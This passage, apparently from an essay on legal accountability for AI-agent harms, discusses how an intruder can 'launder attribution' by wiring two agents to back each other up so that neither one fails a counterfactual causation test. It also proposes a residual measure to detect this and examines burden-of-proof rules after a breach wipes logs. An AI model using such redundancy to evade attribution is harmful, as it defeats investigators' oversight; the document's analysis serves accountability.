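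An intruder can exploit the ordinary test of causation, which asks whether the harm would have happened without a particular agent. Suppose the intruder sets up two agents so that each sends the payment if the other doesn't. Removing either one leaves the theft in place, so neither passes the test. Sardianos and colleagues call this attribution laundering and propose a measure to expose it:

residual = (v(all agents) − sum of v(each agent alone)) / v(all agents)

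Here v of a group of agents is how much the chance of harm falls when investigators replay the incident without them. Removing both agents prevents the theft, so v(all agents) is 1. Removing only one changes nothing, so each agent alone scores 0 and the residual is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. A value near 1 means the combination caused the harm. It doesn't prove bad intent, because a firm that runs a backup agent for reliability would get the same result. Nobody has yet calibrated the measure on real incidents.

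Responsibility also depends on who owed what to whom, which no one can determine from a log. Du and Chen follow the law of negligence and report duty, breach, causation and harm separately. A manager who skipped a required check on a sound loan breached a duty but caused no loss. When they kept the causal facts the same and changed only the duties, their findings of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. Sardianos and colleagues would also consider what each party could have foreseen and who could have intervened. If the lender had ignored warnings about its server, it might therefore have to compensate a customer for a payment the intruder caused.

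### The burden of proof after a breach

Suppose former applicants sue the lender for unlawful discrimination. A week before the lender has to hand over its log, a break-in wipes the server. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the lender staged the break-in or is honest and has lost records that could clear it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little lost logs prove by themselves. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lenders facing such a lawsuit have something to hide. Logs disappear at 10% of those lenders and at 2% of the honest ones, a likelihood ratio of 5. Logs are then missing at 10 lenders with something to hide and 18 honest ones. The loss raises the probability that a lender has something to hide from 10% to 36%, but if courts automatically assumed that missing logs were incriminating, they would punish more honest lenders than dishonest ones.

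There are nevertheless good reasons to put the burden on the operator. The lender decided where to keep its log, and anchoring it would have cost about $2 a day at the prices assumed earlier. It also has the server, the staff and the investigators' reports, while an applicant has only a letter. If applicants had to prove what the missing entries contained, a lender with poor records would be safer in court than one with good records. The EU had planned to help claimants with a rebuttable presumption of causation, but Sardianos and colleagues note that the European Commission withdrew the proposal.

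One reason to leave the burden of proof on the claimant is that the operator may be the victim of a crime. It may have no way to prove that it didn't discriminate, or that it didn't stage the break-in. Under a strict rule, a competitor could also make a firm lose its lawsuits by deleting its log. Firms might respond by concealing breaches.

Furman's committee has drafted a rule for suspected deepfakes, 901(c), that divides a similar burden between the parties. A party alleging that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the item must then show that it is more likely than not authentic. The committee isn't proposing the rule for now, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported having dealt with the problem. The draft doesn't cover logs that an intruder edits by hand, but courts could divide the burden in the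 same way after a breach.

An applicant would first have to show that the lender made a decision about her and that its record is missing or unreliable. Her refusal letter and proof of the break-in could be enough. The lender would then have to show that the break-in was real, preferably with records it doesn't control, such as the hosting provider's, and that it had taken reasonable precautions beforehand. If the lender showed both, the court would decide the case on the remaining evidence. Otherwise, the court could resolve in the applicant's favour the facts that the record should have settled.

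This seems fairer than placing the whole burden on either side, because it holds the lender responsible for its own choices but not the intruder's. It would go further than Rule 37(e), which doesn't cover records lost before anyone could foresee a lawsuit. It would suit only civil cases, because in a criminal trial the prosecution should have to prove its case without relying on the log's absence.

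An honest lender with no anchors and no outside copy could still lose a case it deserved to win. Courts could reduce this risk by expecting less of a ten-person firm than of a large bank. They can already do so under the note to Rule 37(e), which calls for considering a party's resources and litigation experience.
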